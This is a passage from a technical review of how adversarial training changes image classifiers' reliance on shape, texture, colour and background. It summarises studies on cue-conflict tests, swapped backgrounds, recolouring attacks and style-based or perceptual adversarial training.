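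The largest loss in the table comes from altering the contrast, which left the standard ResNet-50 with 83.62% accuracy and the robust ones with about 30%. This result from Gavrikov and colleagues strongly supports the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to visible style, but only for this one kind of style change. It also fits Hsiung and colleagues' finding that robust models fell further behind when an attack could also alter contrast.

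The likely cause is the perturbation budget used in training, not a reliance on contrast to choose labels. Suppose a frog is 90 levels greener than its lily pad. Cutting the contrast to a twentieth leaves a difference of 4.5 levels, which an attacker with a budget of 4/255 could erase. The robust network was trained to ignore differences of that size, so it may no longer detect the frog's outline.

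### The frequency analysis

Gavrikov and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are the broad areas of light and dark in a picture, and high frequencies are its fine detail. Texture depends heavily on high frequencies, whereas shape needs low ones. Pixel attacks on standard networks can exploit fine detail, so adversarial training would make a network less sensitive to it and more dependent on shape.

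They also compared the frequency content of each test set with that of ordinary photographs. They argue that adversarial training lowers accuracy when the two differ strongly, as with altered contrast or added noise, but not when they are similar, as with cue-conflict pictures.

Their own results only partly fit this explanation. The robust ResNet-50s did slightly better than the standard one on pictures reduced to edges (25.62% against 23.75%), even though these have a very different frequency content. Accuracy fell by about 5 points on pictures in false colours, which have a similar frequency content. Blurred pictures keep only low frequencies and so should favour a network that relies on them, but the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 gained only 1.3 points and the ℓ∞-trained one lost half a point.

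Zhang and Zhu found a far larger effect on blurred Caltech-256 pictures, where a robust network scored 71.1% and the standard one 15.8%. On pictures containing only fine detail, the robust network scored 3.6% and the standard one 16.5%. Differences in filter strength may explain why the results differ. The loss of sensitivity to fine detail is the better-supported half of the explanation, since all the robust networks in Gavrikov and colleagues' main results also lost accuracy on pictures containing only fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues say that frequency doesn't explain everything, and cite the transformer's result on stylised images.

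### Shape gains and the claims about style

These results favour the shift claim. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that robust models rely less on imperceptible features, and the cue-conflict pictures suggest that they rely more on shape. Robust models therefore seem to resemble the toy frog classifier that moves its weight from the hidden feature to shape.

The same results are evidence against the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to texture. Most of the robust convolutional networks lost less accuracy than the standard ones when texture changed, and they classified images by texture less often when it conflicted with shape.

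However, as with the texture attacks, some of the standard networks' errors may come from the loss of faint patterns rather than the change in visible texture. The tests are therefore better evidence about how sensitive the networks are to texture changes than about how much they rely on texture.

Stylised images are weaker evidence about colour, because style transfer carries over colour along with texture. For example, a cat with elephant skin is also grey. On Gavrikov and colleagues' false-colour pictures, the standard ResNet-50 scored 95.62% and the robust ones about 91%, a smaller gap than on unaltered ImageNet. This doesn't suggest that the robust models are more sensitive to colour, but the 16 broad classes, such as car and clock, are easy to tell apart without it.

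### Style transfer with a robust network

A robust network can represent style well even if it chooses labels mainly by shape. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, showed this by using classifiers for style transfer, which repeatedly adjusts a picture until a network's internal activations match those for a photograph's content and a painting's style. This method was known to work with VGG networks but poorly with ResNets.

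Nakano replaced the weights of a standard ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and left the rest of the method unchanged. The pictures looked much better, almost as good as VGG-19's but slightly noisier. Nakano picked the best of several settings for each network by hand and judged the pictures by eye.

The proposed explanation is that a standard ResNet's activations respond strongly to faint patterns, so an optimiser can match the painting's activations by adding noise that means nothing to people. Small changes move a robust network's activations much less, so the optimiser has to make visible changes.

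Ilyas and colleagues tested this further in a reply published with Nakano's comment. They found that the choice of network mattered much only for measuring style, and that a standard ResNet worked well for content. They then measured how far a small perturbation could move each layer's activations, relative to the typical distance between two images. The early layers of VGG and AlexNet, which work well for style transfer, were almost as stable as those of the robust ResNet. The later layers of VGG and AlexNet were less stable and failed to transfer style when used alone, whereas even the robust ResNet's last layer could transfer some style.

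So the activations of a robust network correspond more closely to style as people see it, at every depth. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding of extra colour and texture detectors. The result isn't evidence that adversarial training makes classifiers more sensitive to style, because the experiment didn't measure which labels the network assigns. But a robust network still contains the information it would need to rely on style.

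### Criticism of the test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds. The transferred textures also carry colour and pieces of shape, such as parts of a clock face. The textures fill the background as well as the object, so texture takes up more of the picture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

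Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs from 16 classes and measured how much accuracy remained. They removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They shuffled patches in a 3 × 3 grid to disrupt global shape and in a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt local shape.

| Accuracy kept without | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
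| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texture | 80% | 87% | 98% |
| Global shape | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Colour | 92% | 95% | 100% |

They conclude that standard networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, rather than texture. The comparison isn't quite even, because the smoothing filter removed only about half of the texture by their own measure, while the 6 × 6 shuffle removed over 80% of the shape. Still, a network that recognised little besides texture would be unlikely to reach 80% accuracy after heavy smoothing.

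None of the networks they list had gone through adversarial training. If they are right about standard networks, the usual account that adversarial training turns texture-based networks into shape-based ones is wrong about what the networks relied on before that training. The measured differences between robust and standard networks remain, but part of the apparent shift from texture to shape could be a shift from small pieces of shape to larger ones.

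### Retests of robust models

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks, including robust models. They generated pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair use the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. Local texture is identical in both, so a network can classify both correctly only by using the arrangement. The configural shape score is the share of 72 pairs in which a network gets both pictures right. With nine possible animals, guessing would score about 1%.

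A standard ResNet-50 had a configural score of 16.7% (12 pairs), while the best transformers trained on captioned pictures reached 77.8%. Among the adversarially trained networks, shape bias rose with the perturbation budget, but the configural score stayed about the same. Adversarial training therefore makes a network more likely to follow shape in a cue-conflict picture without making it better at combining parts into a whole.

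Doshi and colleagues also confirmed one of the objections to the original pictures. When they removed the conflicting texture from the background but left it on the object, shape bias rose substantially across the 86 networks. The rise was about as large as the one from training on stylised pictures, although the networks hadn't changed.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) challenge the cue-conflict test most directly in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They point out that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy has the same shape bias as one with 80% and 20%. They also found the original pictures hard for people, who identified the shape 78% of the time and the texture only 42%.

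Their replacement test shows shape and texture separately. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, appear as white outlines on black, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. A network's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label among ImageNet's 1,000, so ranking it second scores 1/2. The network's sensitivity to a cue is its average score on the images showing that cue. Its shape preference is its shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

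Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. The old test showed a strong shift towards shape (p = 0.00005). The new one showed no significant shift (p = 0.489), and adversarial training didn't increase sensitivity to either cue. They also tested the same networks with Burgert and colleagues' suppression measure, which showed a significant change in preference, and with an older test that fills silhouettes with textures, which showed none.

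Kim and colleagues treat their null result as evidence for the new test, because they expected adversarial training not to change the balance between shape and texture. The earlier accuracy results make that expectation questionable. Opposite changes among the 12 networks, which had different budgets, could also have cancelled out. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that adversarial training gives the strongest preference for texture on their new pictures, which is hard to reconcile with no shift.

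### Which older conclusions hold up

Much of the apparent conflict may come from how each test draws shape. Robust networks do clearly better than standard ones on silhouettes, where the shape is a large filled area. In Gavrikov and colleagues' tests, ResNet-50's accuracy on silhouettes rose from 48.1% to about 60% with adversarial training. Line drawings showed little or no gain, with accuracy rising by 2 points on edge pictures and falling by 1 or 2 on sketches. Kim and colleagues' shape pictures are also line drawings, so earlier work gives little reason to expect an improvement on them. Robust networks seem to have become better at using large areas with strong boundaries, rather than shape in general.

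Doshi and colleagues reproduced the finding that robust networks tend to classify cue-conflict pictures by shape, as did Kim and colleagues. But the networks' configural scores didn't improve, which counts against the interpretation that they have come to process shape as people do.

The evidence against the claim that adversarial training increases sensitivity to texture comes mainly from accuracy on repainted pictures, and less from the disputed ratio. Convolutional networks usually classified these pictures more accurately after adversarial training, and Kim and colleagues' sensitivity scores show no increase for texture either. The main exceptions are the XCiT transformer and the robust GoogLeNet. No group has yet rerun the repainting tests on a wide range of robust transformers.

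## Tests with swapped backgrounds and added colour cues

Cue-conflict pictures test which properties of an object a network uses, but a network can also use the background, such as the pond that usually appears in a photograph of a frog. Backgrounds are a common kind of spurious feature, and Moayeri and colleagues used them to check whether the trade-off they had derived for linear models also appears in image classifiers. Their results are the best-known evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on a visible spurious feature. Only one of their experiments tests colour directly, and it includes no adversarially trained network.

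The main experiments compare twenty robust networks with two standard ones, all trained on ImageNet. The robust networks are ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, ten trained with ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and ten with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Stronger adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50 to 56.1% for the strongest ℓ2 version and 54.5% for the strongest ℓ∞ version.

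### Swapped backgrounds

The first background test uses ImageNet-9. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built this dataset in *Noise or Signal* from ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and fish. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a new background. In one version, the background comes from another picture of the same class, so a fish stays in water. In the other, it comes from a random class, so the fish may end up on a lawn. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both involve cutting and pasting, so the gap measures the effect of a misleading background rather than damage from editing.

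Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had larger background gaps than the standard ones, but only five of the ten ℓ∞ networks did. Moayeri and colleagues also divided each gap by the accuracy on same-class backgrounds, because the robust networks started with lower accuracy. By this measure, the ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

The second test, Waterbirds, has only two classes, land birds and water birds, pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training set and half of the test set. Moayeri and colleagues kept each network's internal layers fixed, trained a new final layer on the training set, and compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger accuracy gap than the standard network of the same architecture.

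Both tests support an increase in background reliance under ℓ2 training. For ℓ∞ training, five and six out of ten are about what chance would give, although the gaps tended to grow with the budget.

Adversarial training could also widen the gap on Waterbirds just by weakening the features that distinguish a duck from a sparrow, without strengthening the response to water. The new final layer learns from data in which the background matches the type of bird 95% of the time, so it will use the background more if the network's features describe birds poorly.

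### Household photographs and corrupted photographs

Moayeri and colleagues also used two existing test sets to try to separate background reliance from a general loss of accuracy. For ObjectNet, workers photographed household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The damage affects both the object and the background, but the object still appears against its usual background.

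The ratio of accuracy on ImageNet-C's corrupted images to ordinary accuracy was roughly the same for all the networks, but the ratio for ObjectNet was lower for the robust ones. If robust networks were simply worse at everything, neither ratio would be lower for them. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that robust networks do worse specifically when a change breaks spurious correlations.

The contrast is real, but ObjectNet is a poor test of backgrounds alone because it also changes how the object looks. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (2021) reports a test on four 3D objects rendered from different angles. For three of them, the outputs of an ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 varied more with the angle than a standard network's did. Rotation could therefore account for some of the loss on ObjectNet. ImageNet-C may also make robust networks look better than they are, since some of the corruptions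 in its images are noise and adversarial training prepares networks for small pixel changes.

### Noise on the object or around it

Researchers can also test which part of a picture a network uses by adding noise to that part and measuring how much accuracy falls. If accuracy falls by 40 points with noise on a frog but by 10 with noise on the pond, the network seems to depend mainly on the frog. Moayeri and colleagues used two measures of this kind, both of which adjust for differences in how well networks tolerate noise.

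Relative foreground sensitivity uses RIVAL10, a set of photographs in ten broad classes with the objects outlined. The networks need a new final layer for these classes. Relative core sensitivity uses Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the regions that matter for each class. It has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, so the networks can run unchanged.

Under ℓ2 training, foreground sensitivity on RIVAL10 and core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet-1M both fell as the budget rose, so the networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. Under ℓ∞ training, only foreground sensitivity fell. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the results differ because background cues are weaker across 1,000 closely related classes than across ten very different ones. In their linear theory, ℓ∞ training makes a model rely on spurious features only if those features are large enough. This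 explanation is plausible but untested, and the two tests also differ in the new final layer.

Noise is also poorly suited to this comparison. A standard network may recognise a frog partly by fine skin detail, which noise destroys, while a robust network may use broader patches of the frog, which survive. The robust network would then seem less sensitive to the object even if it used the object just as much. Adjusting for overall noise tolerance doesn't fully solve this, because the shift from fine to broad features could affect objects more than backgrounds.

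### Red and green tints

In the experiment closest to a test of style, Moayeri and colleagues made whole CIFAR-10 pictures redder or greener by adding 0.25 to every value in one colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest version, 95% of the aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer were redder and 5% were greener. These proportions were reversed for the dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. In the control, both tints were equally common in every class, so the tint carried no information about the label.

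They trained ResNet-18s on these pictures in the ordinary way, then tested them with and without an attack on pictures that had the same pairing of tints and classes. Accuracy was higher when the tint predicted the label more reliably, and this gain was up to four times as large under attack as without one. The same happened when they made pictures brighter or darker instead of tinting them.

A tint this strong is hard for a pixel attack to remove. To bring a red-tinted picture closer to the green tint than to the red, an ℓ∞ attacker would have to lower the red values and raise the green ones by more than 32 levels each, four times the usual budget of 8. The tint is therefore a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. It still indicates which half of the classes is more likely when the attack has disrupted every other feature.

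So a tint that predicts the label can improve accuracy under attack, which is good evidence against the idea that spurious features always make networks easier to attack. Adversarial training may therefore favour the tint, but the experiment doesn't show that it increases reliance on tint, because none of these networks were adversarially trained. The researchers also didn't reverse the tints at test time, which would have measured how much each network relied on them. A simple way to test the effect of adversarial training would be to train matched standard and robust networks on the tinted pictures, then swap the colours.

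Moayeri and colleagues ran a slightly more direct test using backgrounds. They fine-tuned networks, including the robust ones, on ImageNet-9 pictures with either same-class or random backgrounds, then attacked each network on the kind of picture it had trained on. Informative backgrounds raised every network's accuracy, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack. This again shows that a spurious cue is useful under attack, but it doesn't show that robust networks depend on the cue more than other networks do.

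### The effect of lower clean accuracy

Less accurate networks tend to depend more on backgrounds even without adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues found this on ImageNet-9, and *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) reports a similar pattern across 32 networks, where more expressive networks lost less accuracy on white or textured backgrounds. The weakest standard ImageNet network that Xiao and colleagues tested, a small MobileNet with 67.9% clean accuracy, fell from 69.7% on same-class backgrounds to 56.1% on random ones. This relative loss of 19.5% is slightly more than the 18.9% for the most strongly ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, so dividing by the starting accuracy doesn't remove the effect of low overall accuracy.

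Accuracy doesn't determine background reliance, though. In the same tests, a standard ResNet-50 and an EfficientNet-B0 had almost equal ImageNet accuracy (77.6% and 77.2%), but their relative losses were 7.3% and 14.9%. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted objects filling a quarter of the picture onto random backgrounds. A ResNet-50 with 76.1% clean accuracy lost 19 points compared with the original backgrounds, while a more accurate one (80.3%), trained with heavier data augmentation, lost 28.

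The 2022 results also suggest that low accuracy isn't the whole explanation. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks come in pairs with similar clean accuracy, and the ℓ∞ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs. If low accuracy alone caused the larger gaps, the ℓ∞ networks should have shown them at least as often as the ℓ2 networks.

The weakest ℓ2 budgets, 0.25 and 0.5, lowered clean accuracy by only 2 to 4 points. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks had larger gaps on ImageNet-9, so at least three of the four with these budgets did too, though the count doesn't show how much larger the gaps were. A ResNet-50 deliberately undertrained to 56% accuracy, like Zhang and Zhu's control, would have been a better check on the 18.9% figure.

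### Independent tests with new backgrounds

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* had reported a result in the same direction a year earlier. The paper introduced a tool for altering a 3D scene while watching a network's predictions, and two of the five machine-learning researchers who tried it noticed that the robust network was sensitive to backgrounds. In a follow-up test on ImageNet-9 objects with deliberately misleading backgrounds, a standard ResNet-50 reached 22.3% accuracy and an ℓ2-trained robust one reached 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing.

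In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model to edit animal photographs, changing the background in some and the animal's size or angle in others. The table shows how many percentage points each change reduced accuracy by.

| Change | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 |
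| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Background optimised to cause errors | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the picture | 21.3 | 25.5 |
| Object rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 |

The standard network started from 92.7% accuracy and the robust one from 82.0%, so the robust network's losses are larger in relative terms than in percentage points. Even so, it lost less than the standard network on simpler backgrounds by both measures. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm robustness to changes in object attributes, but the evidence is mixed for ordinary background edits. The robust network's additional loss compared with the standard network was far larger under rotation than with a random background, which strengthens the doubt about ObjectNet.

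Their results also include CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures without adversarial training. Used without further training, CLIP scored 80.0% on the original photographs and lost 20.1 points on random backgrounds, more than the robust ResNet-50 lost. CLIP differs from a ResNet-50 in many ways, but its result shows that a loss of this size can occur without adversarial training.

### Coloured and textured backgrounds

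In *ObjectCompose*, Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) ran the later experiment most relevant to style. They kept the object in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and used a diffusion model to generate a new background from a text prompt. Some prompts named the object's class or described the original scene. Others asked for a red, green, blue or colourful background, or for various textures. The colour and texture rows give the worst result among several prompts. ViT-T is a small standard transformer.

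| Background | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | ResNet-50, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ViT-T, standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98.5% | 95.2% | 83.2% | 95.5% |
| From the class name | 96.7% | 92.4% | 82.7% | 90.5% |
| From a description of the scene | 93.9% | 87.9% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| Coloured | 88.2% | 70.8% | 53.2% | 67.1% |
| Textured | 85.5% | 69.7% | 54.6% | 64.7% |

In realistic new scenes, the standard ResNet-50 and the robust one with stronger adversarial training both kept 95% of their original accuracy. On coloured backgrounds, the standard network kept 90% and the robust one only 64%. Even the weakest adversarial training, which lowered accuracy on the original photographs by just 3 points, increased the loss on coloured backgrounds from 10 points to 24. This is strong evidence that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to the colour and texture around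 an object.

The ℓ2 networks generally did worse still. Malik and colleagues tested three architectures at four strengths. In 11 of the 12 pairs with similar accuracy on the original photographs, the ℓ2 network scored lower than the ℓ∞ network on coloured backgrounds. This agrees with the difference between norms in the 2022 tests.

The comparison with the standard ResNet-50 probably exaggerates the effect of robust training, for two reasons. Malik and colleagues began with photographs that a group of standard networks, including a ResNet-50, usually classified correctly, which favours standard networks. Also, the standard ViT-T matches the weakly trained robust ResNet-50 on the original photographs but did slightly worse on coloured backgrounds, so robust training isn't the only cause of this weakness.

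### From backgrounds to style

Swapping an image's background changes more than its style. Moving a frog from a pond to a desert changes the scene's layout as well as its colours and textures, and ImageNet-9 can't show which of these changes misled the network. The background and the object also occupy different pixels, which strengthens the effect of ℓ2 training in the linear theory. Larger background gaps therefore don't imply that robust networks rely more on an object's own colour or texture, and the stylised-image tests mostly suggest that they rely less on texture.

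Malik and colleagues' coloured backgrounds are closer to a pure style change, but they test sensitivity more than reliance. A bright red background doesn't usually indicate a particular class, so the networks may be failing for another reason, possibly because a vivid or busy background makes the object's outline harder to pick out. Robust networks also did badly in Gavrikov and colleagues' tests with altered contrast, which would fit this explanation. Researchers could help test it by measuring accuracy separately for objects that stand out from the new background and objects that blend into it.

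### Newer and larger networks

The 2022 paper also tested Wide ResNet-50s and five other convolutional architectures, with broadly similar results, but all its robust networks date from 2020 or earlier and were trained with only three attack steps per picture. Newer standard networks are much less affected by background changes. In Li and colleagues' tests, ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, lost 6.0 points when given a random background, less than half the loss of the standard ResNet-50. The ResNet results can't show whether adversarial training would increase ConvNeXt-B's loss.

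Recent follow-ups have not repeated the original comparison. Fatima and colleagues cite the 2022 finding, but they tested how object size and position affect background reliance in standard networks. On random backgrounds, their basic ResNet-50 kept 71% of its original-background accuracy when the pasted object filled a quarter of the picture, but only 23% when it filled a sixteenth. Li and colleagues' robust network also performed worse with small objects, so a new comparison would need to control for object size. Wang and colleagues revisited the trade-off itself in 2026 but tested no photographs.

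## Training against style changes

The comparisons so far measure how trained networks respond to changed colours, textures or backgrounds. Researchers can also add such changes to the training pictures and check whether the network becomes less sensitive to them. If it does, at least part of the sensitivity comes from the lack of such variation in the original training pictures. If the network also stays resistant to pixel attacks, improving one kind of robustness doesn't have to reduce the other.

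### Random recolouring

In the simplest intervention, Hosseini and Poovendran trained a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 pictures together with copies whose hue and saturation they had shifted at random. This network was 89.9% accurate on unaltered pictures, compared with 93.6% for an ordinary VGG16. Under their 1,000-try colour attack, its accuracy fell to 69.1%, while the ordinary network's fell to 5.7%. The attack caused the colour-trained network to misclassify about 23% of the pictures it had originally got right, compared with about 94% for the ordinary network.

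Random shifts work well here because the attacker controls only two numbers per picture, so training soon covers most of the possible shifts. The shifts also stop hue from predicting the label, since a green picture is then no more likely to show a frog than a blue one. This suggests that the ordinary network used colour because colour helped predict the label in its training set. The 3.7-point loss in accuracy may be roughly what colour had contributed, although the ordinary network was a pretrained copy and could have differed in other ways. Hosseini and Poovendran doubted that the new network had learned anything more general, and expected other visible changes to fool it.

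### Learned styles and textures

Xu and colleagues tested how well such training works against other changes. They trained one ResNet-18 on pictures from their own style attack and another on pictures from Bhattad and colleagues' texture attack, then ran four attacks on each.

| | Standard | Texture-trained | Style-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 92.1% | 76.9% | 82.4% |
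| Success of style attack | 100% | 95.7% | 73.3% |
| Success of hue shifts | 62.2% | 69.9% | 48.3% |
| Success of texture attack | 100% | 66.2% | 92.7% |
| Success of pixel attack (4/255) | 99.6% | 62.5% | 92.7% |

Style training helped against the style attack and also against hue shifts, which the network had never seen in training. The hue result says more about the cause, because a network can learn to resist one particular search method, but the hue attack is a random search that shares nothing with the style attack's method. The style-trained network therefore probably does depend less on colour. Xu and colleagues may have miscounted errors, but the improvement remains after the same correction as before, with hue shifts fooling the style-trained network on about 37% of images, compared with 59% for the standard one.

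Texture training cut the success of the pixel attack by 37 points but did nothing against hue shifts. Pixel training had also helped against the texture attack but not against hue shifts. Each kind of training should help against the other attack if the texture attack works partly through faint patterns.

The style attack still succeeded on 73.3% of images against the network trained to resist it. Xu and colleagues call the study preliminary and suggest that style training may be inherently harder than pixel training. Lengthening the search for damaging styles during training from 50 to 200 steps lowered the attack's success from 83.2% to 73.7%, but 400 steps brought almost no further gain. A wider network barely helped, but a deeper one trained with 200 steps lowered the attack's success to 66.4% and raised clean accuracy from 81.9% to 84.5%. Part of the remaining weakness may therefore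 be due to network size. Computing limits held the longer-search runs to 25 passes through the data instead of 100, so these figures probably understate what style training can do.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Training on one attack at a time leaves the others open. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed covering many at once by replacing the pixel budget with a limit on how different two pictures look. Nobody can compute that directly, so they approximate it with a distance between network activations:

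1. Pass both pictures through an image classifier and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in a layer, treat the channel activations as a vector and divide it by its length.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate, and join all the layers into one long vector φ(x).
4. Take the ℓ2 distance between the two vectors:

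$$d(x_1,x_2)=\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

In a layer with one position and two channels, activations of (3, 4) become (0.6, 0.8) after step 2. If an edit swaps them to (4, 3), the distance is about 0.28. If it doubles both to (6, 8), the distance is zero. The measure therefore depends on the relative strength of the patterns at a position, not on their overall strength. In Laidlaw and colleagues' human study, the version using AlexNet's activations had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a change.

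The training objective is the usual one with the new distance in place of the norm:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{d(\tilde{x},x)\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,\tilde{x},\,y)\Big]$$

The attack approximates the inner maximum by taking ten gradient steps that raise the loss, with a penalty for exceeding the distance limit. The penalty's weight grows tenfold over those steps. The attack makes no final correction, so some training pictures end up outside the limit. The "self-bounded" version measures distance using the activations of the network being trained, so the set of allowed changes shifts as the network learns. The other version uses a fixed AlexNet.

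Here are the results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. The recolouring attack is ReColorAdv, and the pixel attack has an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Training | Unaltered | Recolouring attack | Pixel attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% |
| Recolouring, doubled limits | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% |
| Perceptual, self-bounded | 82.4% | 71.0% | 30.2% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 67.5% | 28.7% |
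| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 64.8% | 39.9% |

Self-bounded perceptual training beat training on recolouring itself by 6 points, even though it used no pictures from the recolouring attack. But its clean accuracy was 82.4%, compared with the standard network's 94.8%. The researchers attacked only the training pictures that the network already classified correctly, because attacking all of them lowered clean accuracy to 74.5%.

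Laidlaw and colleagues were surprised by the 6-point lead and guessed that it came from training on a wider range of changes. Doubling the recolouring limits raised accuracy under the attack to 81.2%, 10 points above perceptual training, and kept clean accuracy at 92.0%, which supports their guess. For protection against recolouring alone, allowing larger colour changes in training seems to matter more than using a distance that tracks human perception. On ImageNet-100, direct recolour training was ahead even at the ordinary limits, with 69.3% accuracy under attack compared with 45.1% for self-bounded perceptual training. Its clean accuracy was 90.1%, slightly above the standard network's 89.1%.

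Training a classifier to resist bounded recolouring therefore has little downside. Perceptual training has a larger one because it also has to resist pixel changes and small distortions of position, but it protects against more kinds of change. Under recolour training, accuracy against the position distortions was at most 0.3%, while self-bounded perceptual training reached 46.4% on CIFAR-10.

### When the training attack is too weak

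A classifier may score highly under a style attack only because the attack stopped too soon. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on recolourings found by a ten-step search. Its accuracy was 86.62% against a ten-step attack. Against a 100-step attack with the same limit on colour changes, accuracy fell to 39.11%, because the network had largely learned to defeat the short search rather than to tolerate the recolourings.

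Dai and colleagues reduced the problem with a penalty they call variation regularization. For each training picture, they look for two permitted versions x′ and x″ on which the network's outputs h differ most, and add that difference to the loss:

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta,\,x',\,y)\;+\;\lambda\max_{x',\,x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2$$

Here S(x) is the set of permitted changes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, accuracy under the 100-step attack rose from 39.11% to 72.92%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. When the attack could make colour changes 50% larger than those in training, accuracy rose from 21.75% to 66.02%. The method can triple the computation needed for training.

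This warning applies less to the other experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained with 10 steps but tested recolouring with 200, so their 65.0% reflects a long attack. Xu and colleagues used 2,000 steps in testing, five times as many as in training.

### Learned models of natural variation

Some style changes, such as snow or a failing camera, have no simple formula. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) learn such changes by training an image-to-image network on unlabelled photographs from two conditions, such as low and high contrast, until it can turn one into the other. This gives a function G(x, δ), where δ selects a version of the change instead of being a pattern added to the pixels. The classifier is then trained with the usual adversarial objective, with G(x, δ) in place of x + δ.

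Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes this work, reports gains of as much as 20 to 30 points over adversarially trained classifiers on tasks with changed contrast or brightness. Networks trained on traffic signs in light snow scored up to 15 points higher than other classifiers in heavier snow. A model of variation learned on one dataset also worked on others, so researchers don't need new examples of the change for every task.

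These are the largest gains among many tasks, and they measure accuracy on naturally changed pictures, not on worst-case changes found by search. They are still relevant because Gavrikov and colleagues found pixel-trained networks weakest on contrast. A network can learn to handle contrast changes if its training includes them. But Robey compared pixel-trained networks with model-trained ones and did not repair the pixel-trained networks.

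### Training on stylised pictures

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025), Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues applied repainting to networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They divided each training picture into random cells and repainted the cells in the styles of different paintings. They tested a convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer, both trained from scratch.

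Stylising the whole picture raised the convolutional network's shape-bias score by more than 30 percentage points. Performance on pictures damaged by, for example, noise, blur or reduced contrast, as a share of performance on undamaged ones, rose from 27% to 54% for DeepLabV3+ and from 33% to 58% for SegFormer. Full stylisation made the networks somewhat worse on ordinary street scenes, which inflates these ratios a little, but far too little to explain a doubling. Stylising only a quarter to a half of the cells kept nearly all of the performance on ordinary scenes and part of the gain in robustness.

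Stylised training also raised relative accuracy under a pixel attack by up to 58%. This suggests that training on style also helps against pixel attacks, but a pixel attack still fooled Xu and colleagues' style-trained network 92.7% of the time. The results probably conflict because Hamscher and colleagues used a single-step attack, which can be a misleading test. After training on single-step attacks, one CIFAR-10 network in Robey's thesis scored 94.2% against them but 1.5% against a ten-step attack. The segmentation networks had no single-step training, so they may not do as badly against a stronger attack, but they would have to be tested against one to find out.

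Another result from the same study suggests that shape bias doesn't explain pixel robustness. Hamscher and colleagues trained some networks on pictures they had smoothed to remove texture. These networks had the highest shape-bias scores, partly because the score uses the same smoothing, but they were the least robust to the pixel attack, even less robust than networks trained on ordinary pictures.

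### What transfers between kinds of change

Robustness seems to carry over when the changes in training include something close to the changes in the test. This explains why pixel training helps more against bounded recolouring than recolour training helps against pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, pixel training gave 54.5% accuracy under recolouring, while recolour training gave 8.5% under the pixel attack. Pixel training covers small recolourings along with many other patterns. Training on ReColorAdv leaves most of those other patterns uncovered because the attack can't, for example, darken one green pixel and lighten its identical neighbour.

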